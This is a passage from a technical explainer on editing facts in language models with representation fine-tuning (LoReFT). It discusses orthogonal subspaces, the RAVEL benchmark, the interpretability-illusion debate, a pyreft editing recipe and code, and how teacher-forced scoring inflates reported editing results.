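The change also spreads to other token positions. At each position, every layer computes a key, which determines how much later positions attend to it, and a value, which is the information they take from it. The KV cache stores these keys and values so that they don't have to be recomputed for every new token. An edit at a prompt position changes the keys and values that all later layers compute there, and each generated token then draws on them. Bao and colleagues consider this the main way ReFT and their own prompt-only steering vectors work.

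### Separating several edits by their rows

Orthonormal rows may be more useful for keeping several learned changes apart. Divide the rows of $R$ into two groups, $R_1$ and $R_2$. All the rows are at right angles, so $R_2R_1^T = 0$. If an edit changes the state by $R_1^Tc_1$, the coordinates in the other group become

$$R_2(h + R_1^Tc_1) = R_2h$$

which means that they don't change. Two edits computed from the same hidden state can therefore each reach their own target coordinates.

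*ReFT* split the eight rows of a rank-8 intervention on LLaMA-7B into two groups. It trained one group of four on 1,000 examples of English sentence openings with German endings, and the other on 1,000 examples of following instructions. Each example updated only its own group's parameters. The model was then asked, in English, how to reduce air pollution. With only the German rows active, it produced a fragment of German about making the air clean. With only the instruction rows active, it gave a numbered list of suggestions in English. With both groups active, it gave a list of suggestions in German, a combination neither group was trained on.

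A question about stopping a Linux process gave a similar pattern. But the developers showed only these two prompts and reported no scores. They also didn't compare the results with those from overlapping subspaces, so it is unclear whether making the subspaces orthogonal helped. Even perfect separation in one layer wouldn't stop the two changes from interacting in later layers.

Zhou (2025), in *Compositional Subspace Representation Fine-tuning for Adaptive Large Language Models*, extended the idea with a method called CS-ReFT. It trains several LoReFT functions, each with its own $R_i$, $A_i$ and $b_i$, along with a small network called a router that switches them on or off for each prompt:

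$$h' = h + \sum_i \alpha_i R_i^T(A_ih + b_i - R_ih)$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the router's output for function $i$, rounded to 0 or 1 in the experiment. With four functions on Llama-2-7B, CS-ReFT won 93.94% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test in which another language model compares replies with reference replies. LoReFT had won 85.60%. An AI system called Zochi developed the method, ran the experiments and wrote the paper. Human experts checked the code and results.

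Zhou attributes the gain to keeping each skill in a separate subspace, but the method doesn't enforce that separation. Each $R_i$ has orthonormal rows, but neither the formulas nor the training objective requires the rows of different matrices to be orthogonal. For instance, $R_1 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $R_2 = (1, 0, 0)$ both satisfy the constraint, yet an edit that moves the state by 1.8 along $R_1$ also raises its coordinate along $R_2$ by 1.08.

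CS-ReFT's router reads only the first token, which in a model like Llama-2 can't attend to anything after it. If all prompts begin with the same marker or template, as is common, the router receives the same input each time and can't choose between skills. The router's first layer alone would need about 8.4 million weights, but the reported size of the whole method is 0.0098% of the model, or under 0.7 million, so that figure apparently leaves the router out. CS-ReFT's high score is weak evidence that orthogonal subspaces prevent interference, and none of the tests involved editing facts.

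### Can a subspace isolate one fact about a city?

An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome should not change its height. This is possible only if the model represents the two facts in a way that lets an editor change one without the other. Huang and colleagues built the RAVEL benchmark to test how well interpretability methods can separate such attributes. It covers five kinds of entity, including cities, Nobel laureates and verbs, each with several attributes. A city's attributes are its country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

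The tests swap part of a hidden state between prompts, as in distributed alignment search. The model reads "Paris is in the continent of" while the researchers replace part of the hidden state at the last token of "Paris" with the corresponding part from a sentence about Tokyo. If the subspace encodes the continent, the model should answer "Asia". The researchers then make the same swap on "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". The cause score is the percentage of swaps that change the intended attribute, the isolation score is the percentage that leave other attributes unchanged, and the final score is the average of the two.

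Huang and colleagues used Llama2-7B and compared ordinary alignment search with a multi-task version. Ordinary search trains the subspace only to change the intended attribute. The multi-task version also trains it to preserve the others. These are results for cities that did not appear in training:

| Attribute to change | Ordinary: cause | Ordinary: isolation | Multi-task: cause | Multi-task: isolation |
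|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86.4 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Average of all six | 73.0 | 51.3 | 57.1 | 89.8 |

Both versions use orthonormal rows, so the projection can't explain why one isolates attributes better than the other. The difference came from training examples that specified what should stay the same. An ordinary fact edit is trained only to produce the new answer, so it is closer to the version without those examples, which preserved a city's other attributes in only 30.1% of cases when it changed the country.

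The multi-task subspace isolated attributes better, but it also changed the intended attribute less often. This trade-off was most extreme for the past tense of verbs. The ordinary subspace changed the past tense in 92.0% of tests on new verbs but preserved the verb's other attributes in only 11.9%. With multi-task training, the subspace preserved the other attributes in 88.4% of tests but changed the past tense in only 1.2%.

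Across all five kinds of entity, the ordinary search scored 56.5% on new entities and 57.3% on new prompt wordings, and the multi-task version scored 60.1% and 65.6%. Swapping the entire hidden state scored about 40% on both. An intervention that did nothing would score just under 50%, because it would preserve nearly every attribute and change none, so even the best method was only modestly better than leaving the model alone on new entities.

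Some attributes were especially hard to separate. With all five supervised methods that the researchers tried, changing a city's country tended to change its language, and latitude and longitude also moved together. Language and continent were easier to separate. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that scoring such swaps assumes that different variables occupy non-overlapping parts of a network's activations, which may not be true of real models. Country and language seem to violate this assumption. Some entanglement may help when editing facts, though. If an edit moves a city to another country, a change of language could count as good portability, but a change of latitude might or might not be right.

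For the country attribute, the multi-task isolation score also varied with depth, rising from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, and the best overall score came at layer 16. Larger subspaces generally changed the intended attribute more often but also disturbed more of the others. Most attributes did best with 512 or 2,048 dimensions, far more than the 12 or fewer of a typical fact edit. A RAVEL subspace has to carry the country of any city, while an edit only has to produce one new answer, so the scores don't predict how often an edit will fail. They are still a good reason not to expect isolation from a subspace that wasn't trained for it.

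### The dispute over illusory subspaces

A swap may also change the output through a part of the network that normally doesn't affect it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called this an interpretability illusion and demonstrated it with a tiny network. The network turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third. The output is therefore always $x$, and it comes from the third number. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is zero for every input.

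A swap along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ leaves the third number unchanged. With base input 1, whose hidden state is (1, 0, 1), and source input 5, whose hidden state is (5, 0, 5), the swap gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is $0 + 4 + 1 = 5$. Swapping the third number would have produced the same output. Here, the swap transferred the difference between the inputs from the first number to the second, which changed the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first number's direction causally disconnected and the second's dormant.

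They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The model had to complete sentences such as one in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands something to someone. The correct last word is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Each feed-forward step in this model expands the hidden state to 3,072 numbers and then compresses it back to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the larger vector can't affect anything later. The researchers used alignment search to find one direction in that vector and another in the ordinary hidden state after the same layer. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed, where a value above 100% means that the preference reverses on average.

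| What the researchers swapped | Inside the feed-forward step | Hidden state after the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

Inside the feed-forward step, most of the effect depended on a component that can't influence the output by itself, and swapping the whole vector did not help at all. The direction in the hidden state passed both checks. No part of the hidden state is disconnected from everything later, so the researchers counted a component there as disconnected if three attention heads known to matter for the task didn't read it. They argue that the hidden state is less prone to the illusion because everything earlier layers contribute at a position has to pass through it.

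Makelov and colleagues found the same problem with facts. In GPT2-XL, they found directions inside feed-forward layers that made the model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of those directions. They also showed that such a swap corresponds closely to a small weight change like the ones ROME makes. This could explain why other researchers found that ROME can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it.

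In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed alignment search, object to the word "illusion". They argue that these subspaces reflect how networks actually distribute information, and that a good method should find them. Inputs naturally cause variation in directions that later steps ignore, so a faithful subspace will often contain a disconnected part.

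To support this, they applied the removal test to the third number in the tiny network, which actually carries the information. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping from input 5 into input 1 along the remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect survives. By this standard, the genuine direction would count as an illusion.

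That result depends on the remainder's length, which is less than one, so a swap along it moves the state too little. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales such vectors to length one, and they expect this to strengthen their objection. In this example it weakens the objection, because the rescaled swap gives 5 and the entire effect survives. But the supposedly illusory direction then passes the test too, since only one direction in the tiny network affects the output and both remainders point along it. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions here, which supports the broader objection even though the specific number doesn't.

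Wu and colleagues also consider the language-model evidence weak. The swaps inside the feed-forward step made GPT-2 Small choose the other name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Their own work on the Alpaca model had reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this complaint. They argue that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that shifts the preference by nearly half is significant even if it rarely changes the final choice.

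For fact editing, the disagreement matters less than the shared view that a subspace can change an answer without being the part of the network that normally determines it. Makelov and colleagues found this problem to be less likely in the hidden state, where LoReFT acts. But their experiments swapped in values from real prompts, whereas LoReFT learns its target. It does not need a disconnected direction to supply the difference, because $b$ can push the state along a dormant direction directly. *ReFT* suggests that the method may work by creating new causal pathways. Such an edit could be fully reliable on its own prompt and still fail on portability if the model answers related questions through the old pathway.

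## Making an edit: positions, layers, rank and training

To make an edit with LoReFT, a person has to choose the token positions, the layers, the rank and how to train the function. Liu, Li and colleagues tested one complete set of these choices on fact edits. Their settings are a good starting point, although the positions and layers came from values recommended for other tasks.

### A recipe for one fact

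| Setting | Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B | Gemma 1.1 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 12 | 12 |
| Positions | last three prompt tokens and all answer tokens | the same |
| Layers | 9, 18, 24 and 28 | 18, 20, 22 and 24 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Maximum training steps | 40 | 40 |
| Stop when the loss falls below | 0.01 | 0.01 |

These settings apply to facts edited one at a time. For batches of facts, the researchers lowered the learning rate to 0.0001 and allowed 70 steps. An edit of the US president would go as follows:

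1. Write the request as a prompt, "The president of the United States is", and a new answer, "Donald Trump".
2. Find the positions to edit. If each word is one token, they are "United", "States" and "is" in the prompt, and "Donald" and "Trump" in the answer.
3. Attach one LoReFT function to each of the four layers and freeze the model's own weights.
4. Run the model on the prompt and answer together, compute the loss on the answer tokens, and adjust $R$, $A$ and $b$ in every layer to reduce it.
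5. Repeat step 4 until the loss falls below 0.01, or for 40 steps at most.
6. Save $R$, $A$ and $b$ for each layer.
7. To use the edit later, load the original model, attach the saved functions and apply them at the matching positions of each new prompt.

### Training on the new answer

The loss in step 4 is the cross-entropy of the new answer. For a prompt $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, it is

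$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns with the functions attached. Each term is zero if the model is certain of the correct token and grows as the token becomes less probable.

The formula uses teacher forcing, so the model always receives the correct earlier answer tokens. It must predict "Donald" after "is" and "Trump" after "is Donald", even if it would have generated "Joe" on its own. One run of the model gives both predictions, because each position attends only to itself and earlier ones.

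Suppose the unedited model gives "Donald" a probability of 2%, and gives "Trump" a probability of 90% after "Donald". The loss is then 3.91 + 0.11 = 4.02. Almost all of it comes from the first token, so training mostly raises that token's probability. If the probabilities rise to 99.5% and 99.8%, the loss is 0.005 + 0.002 = 0.007, and training stops.

A loss of 0.01, summed over the answer's tokens, corresponds to a probability of about 99% for the whole answer. Each token then has a probability of at least about 99%, so a model that always picks the most probable token will generate the full answer, provided that the functions act at the same positions as in training. Many training libraries average the loss over the tokens instead, which makes the threshold slightly looser, at about 98% for a two-token answer.

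Training beyond this point would keep moving the hidden states without changing the answer, and a larger move could do more damage elsewhere. Liu and colleagues found that early stopping helped, and they added the same rule to AdaLoRA, a LoRA variant in their comparison. With these settings, an edit took about nine seconds on Llama 3 8B.

As with ordinary fine-tuning on one prompt, this loss by itself rewards neither generality nor locality.

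### The same steps in code

The ReFT developers released a Python library for this kind of training, Stanford NLP's *pyreft*. Once the base model and its tokenizer are loaded, a minimal edit looks like this:

```python
prompt, answer = "The president of the United States is", " Donald Trump"

# one rank-12 function on the output of layer 18
edit = pyreft.LoreftIntervention(embed_dim=4096, low_rank_dimension=12)
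config = pyreft.ReftConfig(representations={
    "layer": 18, "component": "block_output",
    "low_rank_dimension": 12, "intervention": edit})
reft_model = pyreft.get_reft_model(model, config)
reft_model.set_device("cuda")

# train on the new answer, editing only the last prompt token
data = pyreft.make_last_position_supervised_data_module(
    tokenizer, model, [prompt], [answer])
args = transformers.TrainingArguments(
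    output_dir="./tmp", num_train_epochs=40, learning_rate=3e-4)
pyreft.ReftTrainerForCausalLM(
    model=reft_model, tokenizer=tokenizer, args=args, **data).train()

# use the edit
tokens = tokenizer(prompt, return_tensors="pt").to("cuda")
last = tokens["input_ids"].shape[-1] - 1
_, output = reft_model.generate(
    tokens, unit_locations={"sources->base": (None, [[[last]]])},
    intervene_on_prompt=True, max_new_tokens=5)

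# save it
reft_model.set_device("cpu")
reft_model.save(save_directory="./president_edit")
```

The code above edits one position in one layer. The full recipe needs a configuration entry for each of the four layers, training data that list all the positions to edit, and a stopping rule to replace the fixed 40 passes. Liu and colleagues ran their experiments in a different toolkit, EasyEdit, with their own implementation of ReFT.

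The user has to pass the positions in `unit_locations` with every call to `generate`, and they must match the positions used in training. The label "sources->base" comes from interchange interventions. LoReFT has no source prompt, so the source slot contains `None`.

To restore the edit in a new session, the user loads the unmodified base model and calls `pyreft.ReftModel.load("./president_edit", model)`. Several edits can share one copy of the base model in memory.

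### How large the edit is

With $2rd + r$ parameters per function and one function in each of four layers, the total is

$$4 \times (2 \times 12 \times 4096 + 12) = 4 \times 98{,}316 = 393{,}264$$

This matches the figure Liu and colleagues report for both Llama models. It is about 0.005% of the size of Llama 3 8B and would take up about 0.8 megabytes at two bytes per number. Gemma's hidden states have 3,072 numbers, so its total is 294,960.

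Each layer uses the same function at every edited position, since separate functions for the three prompt tokens alone would have tripled the total. Sharing is practically unavoidable for the answer tokens because answers vary in length. The shared function has to make "Donald" probable at one position and "Trump" at the next, which it can do because its target depends on the hidden state.

The number of edited positions stayed fixed in the 2024 experiments, but in the fact-editing recipe it grows with the length of the answer. The president edit changes five positions in four layers, or 20 hidden states, and a 40-token answer would raise that to 43 positions and 172 hidden states. When the edited model runs on a new prompt, the end of the answer can't be determined in advance, so the software has to edit every token that the model generates.

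*ReFT* classifies an earlier method, RED, as an adapter (a small trained module inserted into the network) because RED edits every position, including generated ones. By that standard, the recipe is between ReFT and an adapter. Editing the answer tokens should help with long answers, where prompt-only interventions tend to weaken, but it also means the function acts throughout every reply, including those unrelated to the president.

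### Which tokens to edit

*ReFT* reports that editing several positions always worked better than editing one in its experiments, although editing too many could slow training. It also recommends sharing parameters between positions, which reduces the number of parameters and sometimes improves results. Its best setting for instruction following edited the first five and last five prompt tokens. This advice comes from training on whole tasks, so it may not carry over to editing a single fact.

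The last prompt token is a natural choice because the model predicts the answer from that position. It is also easy to find, but every prompt has one, so the edit acts on every prompt. In a chat model, the last few tokens usually belong to a fixed template that marks the end of the user's message. The tokens at the edited positions are then the same for every question, so the function's output can differ between questions only because of information that attention has already moved to those positions.

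The alternative is to edit at the last token of the subject's name, as REMEDI does. An edit there leaves prompts about other subjects untouched, but the software has to find the subject in each prompt, including under other names such as "US" or "America". The hidden state there can also lack information about the question. It is the same at "Paris" in "Paris is located in" and "Paris is twinned with", because that token can't attend to anything after it. The function therefore makes the same change in both prompts, and later layers have to use that change only for the location.

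The choice of token also limits which layers can be used. A change at the subject must happen early enough for attention to carry it to the final position, but a change at the final position can work at any layer.

Some evidence favours the subject token. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) note in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that ROME works better on average when it targets the last subject token than when it targets another token. But ROME changes the weights, so this doesn't establish which position is better for ReFT. Using the last three prompt tokens is a compromise that sometimes covers both positions. Those tokens include "States" in "The president of the United States is", but not "Paris" in "Paris is located in".

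Training could also determine the positions. HyperDAS, a 2025 extension of distributed alignment search, trains a second network to select both the token position and the subspace, though its purpose is to find where a model represents an attribute, not to edit facts. Liu and colleagues suggest another approach but leave it for future work. Their variant of ReFT gives each row of $R$ a weight computed from the hidden state. If training pushed most weights to exactly zero, the function would do nothing at positions where all of them were zero, so the weights would determine which positions it edits.

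### Does it help to know where a fact is stored?

It seems reasonable to find the layer where the model stores a fact and make the edit there. Hase and colleagues tested this idea with causal tracing, a technique that measures which hidden states carry the information needed for an answer. It works in three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save the hidden states. In this example, "Seattle" had a probability of 92.3%.
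2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens of the subject, "The Space Needle". The probability fell to 0.1%.
3. Repeat the noisy run, restoring some of the saved states each time. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the answer those states carry.

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly. They restored the outputs of feed-forward steps in groups of five neighbouring layers, then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of several layers. Edits did not work best where tracing found the most information. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

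Those percentages are less dramatic than they look because ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. But the result also held in broader tests with more variation to explain, which covered four editing methods and five kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

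Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers because the hidden state accumulates information from all of them. This explanation should also apply to ReFT, since LoReFT directly overwrites part of the hidden state. Their experiments used only weight edits on models of up to 6 billion parameters, but the results are a good reason not to spend effort tracing a fact before editing it.

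### Choosing layers by studying finished edits

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, looked instead at what changes inside a model after an edit succeeds. They edited GPT2-XL and Llama 2 7B with ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and a method that puts the new fact in the prompt. For each attention and feed-forward step, they measured how much its output raised the log-probability of a word $y$ when added to the hidden state $h$ at the last position:

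$$C(y) = \log p(y \mid h + c) - \log p(y \mid h)$$

Here $c$ is the output of that step. They then compared these contributions before and after editing. In successful edits, attention steps in the middle and late layers did most to promote the new answer, while attention and feed-forward steps together suppressed the old one.

MEGA is based on this pattern and edits hidden states without changing weights. It records last-token states for two sets of prompts, one for the old behaviour and one for the new, and reduces these states to 512 dimensions. It then computes a linear map that turns the first distribution into the second and applies it across a range of layers. A separate detector checks whether a prompt concerns the edited fact, and the model runs unchanged if it doesn't. LoReFT's target, $Ah + b$, is also a linear map plus a constant, but LoReFT learns it by making the answer more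 probable, whereas MEGA fits its map to recorded states.

On 120 false facts from CounterFact, MEGA made Llama 2 give the new answer to 99% of the original prompts and 91% of rephrasings, and preserved 89% of unrelated facts. MEMIT did about as well overall, scoring 100%, 83% and 94%. MEGA did much better on prompts containing an objection to the new answer and a request to reconsider, scoring 100% and 97% on two versions, compared with 12% and 54% for MEMIT. MEGA did less well on a second dataset, Popular, which tests the consequences of an edit. Its average with Llama 2 was 42%, below ROME's 50%, and it preserved other facts about the same subject in only 33% of tests, compared with 53% for ROME.

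The most useful results for choosing layers come from moving the layer range up and down in GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers numbered from 0. The table gives the percentage of edits that produced the new answer on the original prompt.

| Layers edited | Attention output only | Hidden state after attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 0–25 | 18.3 | 21.7 |
| 15–40 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
| 20–36 | 85.8 | 98.3 |
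| 22–47 | 89.2 | 99.2 |
| 31–47 | 22.5 | 100.0 |

The first column supports the analysis, since editing attention outputs worked best in the middle-to-late range and poorly at either end. The second column is closer to what ReFT does, and every range in it that included layers 31 to 36 worked almost perfectly. An older method, SAKE, edits only the final layer and also reached 99%. The analysis therefore helped rule out the early layers, but simply editing late layers would have worked just as well.

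Even that rule may not apply to ReFT. MEGA's map is fitted without accounting for later layers, so they may restore the old answer after an early edit. ReFT's training does account for them, and in the *Alice in Wonderland* test ReFT worked at almost every depth. *ReFT* recommends starting with all layers and then removing some to save parameters. Its best settings used every layer for arithmetic, but only layers 3, 9, 18 and 24 for following instructions. Those four are close to the layers used in the fact-editing recipe.

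Liu and colleagues used their weighted variant of ReFT to make 100 edits to Llama 2 one after another, first with the standard settings and then with all layers and a rank of 16. Reliability rose from 73% to 77% and generality from 68% to 73%, but locality fell from 98% to 95%. For plain ReFT, the same change would increase the number of parameters from 393,264 to about 4.2 million. The gain is modest for such an increase, and since the layers and the rank changed together, it's unclear which of them helped.

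### How high the rank should be

ReFT's developers advise starting with a rank below 32, for example 4, because higher ranks add parameters without always improving results. The faulty initialization described earlier may be part of the reason higher ranks don't always help. Liu and colleagues also found no benefit from ranks above 16 in their all-layer test.

In a rank-12 edit, some dimensions moved the hidden state far less than the most active one, and the number of these nearly inactive dimensions varied with the type of knowledge. Some facts therefore need fewer than 12 dimensions.

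A very low rank, though, limits how differently the function can respond to different prompts. At rank 1, the function can move the hidden state only along a single line, and one linear formula determines how far. The function has to use that formula both to produce the answer and to distinguish the right prompts from the wrong ones. Rank 12 provides twelve such formulas, so the function can learn more varied responses.

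### How much one intervention can hold

A long answer is not a reason to choose a high rank. In the *Alice in Wonderland* test, the rank-1 function stored 2,048 tokens with only 4,097 parameters. *ReFT* also reports that the 13B version of the model did well up to 2,560 tokens.

The book is an easy test because the model had very likely seen it during its original training, so the function may only have needed to trigger text that the weights already contained. When the developers scrambled the word order, the model reproduced much less, and it could reproduce only about 128 random tokens. That is a better estimate of how much new text the function can supply by itself, and it is still far more than a name requires.

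A second test measured how many answers one function could store. Each prompt was a label with a different ID number, paired with one random token. A rank-1 function could reliably store up to 256 pairs, with almost perfect recall at layer 20 of the 13B model.

This is surprising because the function had no $Ah$ term, so it set the same coordinate to $b$ for every label. The differences between the answers must have come from the rest of the hidden state, which still varied with the ID number, and from how the frozen later layers combined it with the fixed coordinate. The trained direction and value gave the right token in all 256 cases.

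These tests measure the capacity to memorise. A random token has no rephrasings or consequences, so the tests can't measure generality or portability. A function could store "Donald Trump" as the response to one exact prompt, much as it stored a random token for an ID number, and the training loss would be as low as if the edit generalised.

Training can also affect answers to unrelated questions. Stanford NLP trained a rank-4 function on ten questions with replies written in emoji, and warned that with so little data it might memorise them. But when asked an eleventh question, about dog breeds, the model also replied in emoji. This is the desired result when changing a model's style, but a fact edit should not spread to unrelated questions.

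## Checking that an edit worked

A low training loss shows only that the edited model gives the new answer on the training prompt. Checking anything else requires asking the model other questions and scoring its replies. Editing papers use three kinds of score, and the same model can do well on one and poorly on another.

### Three ways to score an answer

Let $x$ be a prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_m)$ the desired answer. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

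Token accuracy uses teacher forcing, as the training did, and measures how often the most probable next token is the right one:

$$T = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_v\, p(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}) = y_i\big]$$

A probability comparison asks only whether the model finds the new answer more probable than the old one:

$$C = \mathbf{1}\big[p(y^{\text{new}} \mid x) > p(y^{\text{old}} \mid x)\big]$$

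Exact match lets the model generate its own text $\hat{y}$ and compares that with the wanted answer:

$$E = \mathbf{1}[\hat{y} = y]$$

Suppose a weak version of the president edit leaves "Joe" at 45% probability after the prompt and raises "Donald" to 40%. The model gives "Trump" a 99% probability after "Donald" and "Biden" an 80% probability after "Joe".

- Probability comparison: "Donald Trump" has 0.40 × 0.99 = 0.396 and "Joe Biden" has 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.36, so the edit passes.
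- Token accuracy: the top first token is "Joe", which is wrong, but once the software supplies "Donald", the top second token is "Trump". The edit scores 50%.
- Exact match: a model that always picks the most probable token writes "Joe Biden", so the edit fails.

A user of this model would say the edit had failed. The 50% score doesn't show progress, because an unedited model that completes "Donald" with "Trump" also scores 50%.

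Unedited models can also score above zero on real benchmarks. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) reports a token accuracy of 26% for an unedited Llama 3 8B on ZsRE, a standard set of factual questions, and 0.9% on CounterFact. *Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which compares probabilities, lists an unedited GPT2-XL at 20.7% on CounterFact, so the model already preferred the false new answer for about a fifth of the edits.

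Perfect token accuracy under teacher forcing, like a low training loss, implies that a model that always picks the top token will generate the full answer on its own when given the same prompt. Scores below 100% can still mislead, and the score doesn't cover what the model writes after the answer.

### From single answers to the four criteria

Reliability is the average of one of these scores over the edit prompts, generality is the average over rephrasings, and portability is the average over questions about consequences, each with its own correct answer. Locality compares the model with its former self:

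$$L = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{top token after the edit} = \text{top token before the edit}\big]$$

The benchmarks differ in what they ask and, by convention, in how they score it:

| Benchmark | Facts to edit | Usual success score | Locality prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | questions with short answers | token accuracy | unrelated trivia questions |
| CounterFact | 21,919 false statements | probability comparison | other subjects with the same relation |
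| WikiData recent | facts recently added to Wikidata | token accuracy | mostly other facts about the same subject |
| WikiData counterfact | false facts about well-known subjects | token accuracy | mostly other facts about the same subject |

These conventions aren't fixed, and many papers apply token accuracy to CounterFact as well. Some also score locality against an answer key. In Liu, Chen and colleagues' table for GPT2-XL, the editing method AlphaEdit scores 25.9% on ZsRE "specificity", but the unedited model scores only 24.7%. With the before-and-after formula, the unedited model would score 100% by definition.

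*Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines the ideal edit more generally. Each fact has an equivalent set of prompts, which contains every way of asking for it, and a set of unrelated prompts. An edit should change every answer in the equivalent set and none in the unrelated set. After many edits, a prompt counts as unrelated only if it is unrelated to every edited fact. A benchmark can sample only a few prompts from each set. Prompts about an edit's consequences, such as the name of the first lady, belong to neither set.

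### How teacher forcing inflated the results

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues tested how much the scoring affects the results. Their QAEdit test set has 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets. They used GPT-4 to extract the subjects and rephrase the questions, and added a random locality question from ZsRE to each entry. They edited only facts the model had gotten wrong, one at a time, starting from the original model each time.

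Six editing methods averaged 96.8% reliability on Llama-2-7b-chat with the usual scoring, but 38.5% when the model had to answer freely. The choice of QAEdit as the benchmark explains little of this drop, since reliability across three models also fell from about 96% to 44% on ZsRE and 56% on CounterFact.

The new procedure differs from the old one in four ways, and the researchers measured each on 3,000 questions with Llama 3 8B. Each row in this table keeps the changes from the rows above it. The WISE method stores edits in a separate copy of some of the weights.

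| Scoring procedure | Fine-tuning | ROME | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question, teacher forcing, share of tokens correct | 100.0 | 98.5 | 90.8 |
| Add "Please answer the question" and a Q/A format | 93.7 | 93.0 | 83.8 |
| Let the model generate its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 59.2 |
| Have GPT-4o-mini mark the answer right or wrong | 75.1 | 78.3 | 48.2 |
| Stop at a full stop, new line or end marker, not at the answer's length | 52.8 | 55.6 | 10.8 |

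The last change lowered scores the most. Teacher forcing supplies both the tokens and the length of the correct answer, so the old scoring ignores anything the model would write after it. With this change alone, and without the added instruction, fine-tuning's score fell from 100% to 20.2%. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another correctly began its answer with "April 1st" but then claimed that the day ends at noon on April 2nd.

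Some of these failures are arguably failures to stop generating text. The judge had instructions to reject a correct answer if the model kept repeating it, so 38.5% understates how often the model produced the new fact. It is still the right figure for anyone who would pass on the model's text without reading it.

Free generation also changed how the methods ranked. On Llama-2-7b-chat, WISE scored 99.8% and ROME 95.5% with the old scoring, but with the new scoring WISE fell to 21.6% and ROME to 58.5%. On CounterFact rephrasings, however, five of the 17 combinations of method and model scored higher with the new scoring, perhaps because the judge accepts a name that appears a few words late.

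### What this means for ReFT's scores

Liu, Li and colleagues, who ran the main study of ReFT as a fact editor, describe the four criteria in words but give no formulas. They used the EasyEdit toolkit. Its documentation, ZJUNLP's *Evaluate*, specifies token accuracy for reliability and generality, and agreement between outputs before and after the edit for locality. Yang, Sun and colleagues inspected EasyEdit's code as of February 2025 and found that it appended the correct answer to the prompt. EasyEdit added their free-generation test on 4 March 2025, alongside the original scoring.

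Liu, Li and colleagues also copied some competitors' results, including those of WISE, from 2024 papers and listed them beside their own. The WISE paper measured its results with teacher forcing. The ReFT scores were almost certainly measured the same way, because otherwise the comparison would not make sense.

Where ReFT reached perfect reliability, as it did on most single edits, the model should therefore generate the right tokens on the exact edit prompt, provided that the functions act at the same positions as in the test. Scores below 100% are harder to interpret. A generality of 60% could mean that 60% of answers were fully right, or that every answer was partly right. Portability scores have the same problem. If the correct answer is "Melania Trump", a model that would name Jill Biden as first lady still gets half marks if it predicts "Trump" after being given "Melania".

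The scores also don't show whether the model stops after the answer. ReFT could be especially vulnerable to this problem because, in the recipe described earlier, the functions act on answer tokens as well as on the prompt. A teacher-forced test stops at the end of the known answer. In ordinary use, the functions keep acting on every later token, which training on the answer alone doesn't cover. Yang, Sun and colleagues didn't include ReFT among their six methods, so the size of the drop for ReFT is unknown.

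Teacher forcing remains common. Jeong and colleagues cite criticism of it but still use token accuracy for their main results and report free-generation scores in an appendix.

### Easy and hard locality prompts

Measured locality depends heavily on which other questions the tester asks. For the president edit, "When was the clock tower built in London?" is an easy test. Its subject, relation and kind of answer all differ from those of the edited fact, so even a poorly targeted edit may not change the model's answer.

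"The president of France is" is a harder test because it has the same relation as the edited prompt and nearly the same wording. CounterFact's locality prompts are deliberately difficult in this way. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, the locality prompts are about other things in Paris. Yang, Sun and colleagues measured locality after single edits to Llama 3 8B with the old scoring. Fine-tuning scored 95.3% on ZsRE but 24.3% on CounterFact. ROME's drop was much smaller, from 99.4% to 93.1%.

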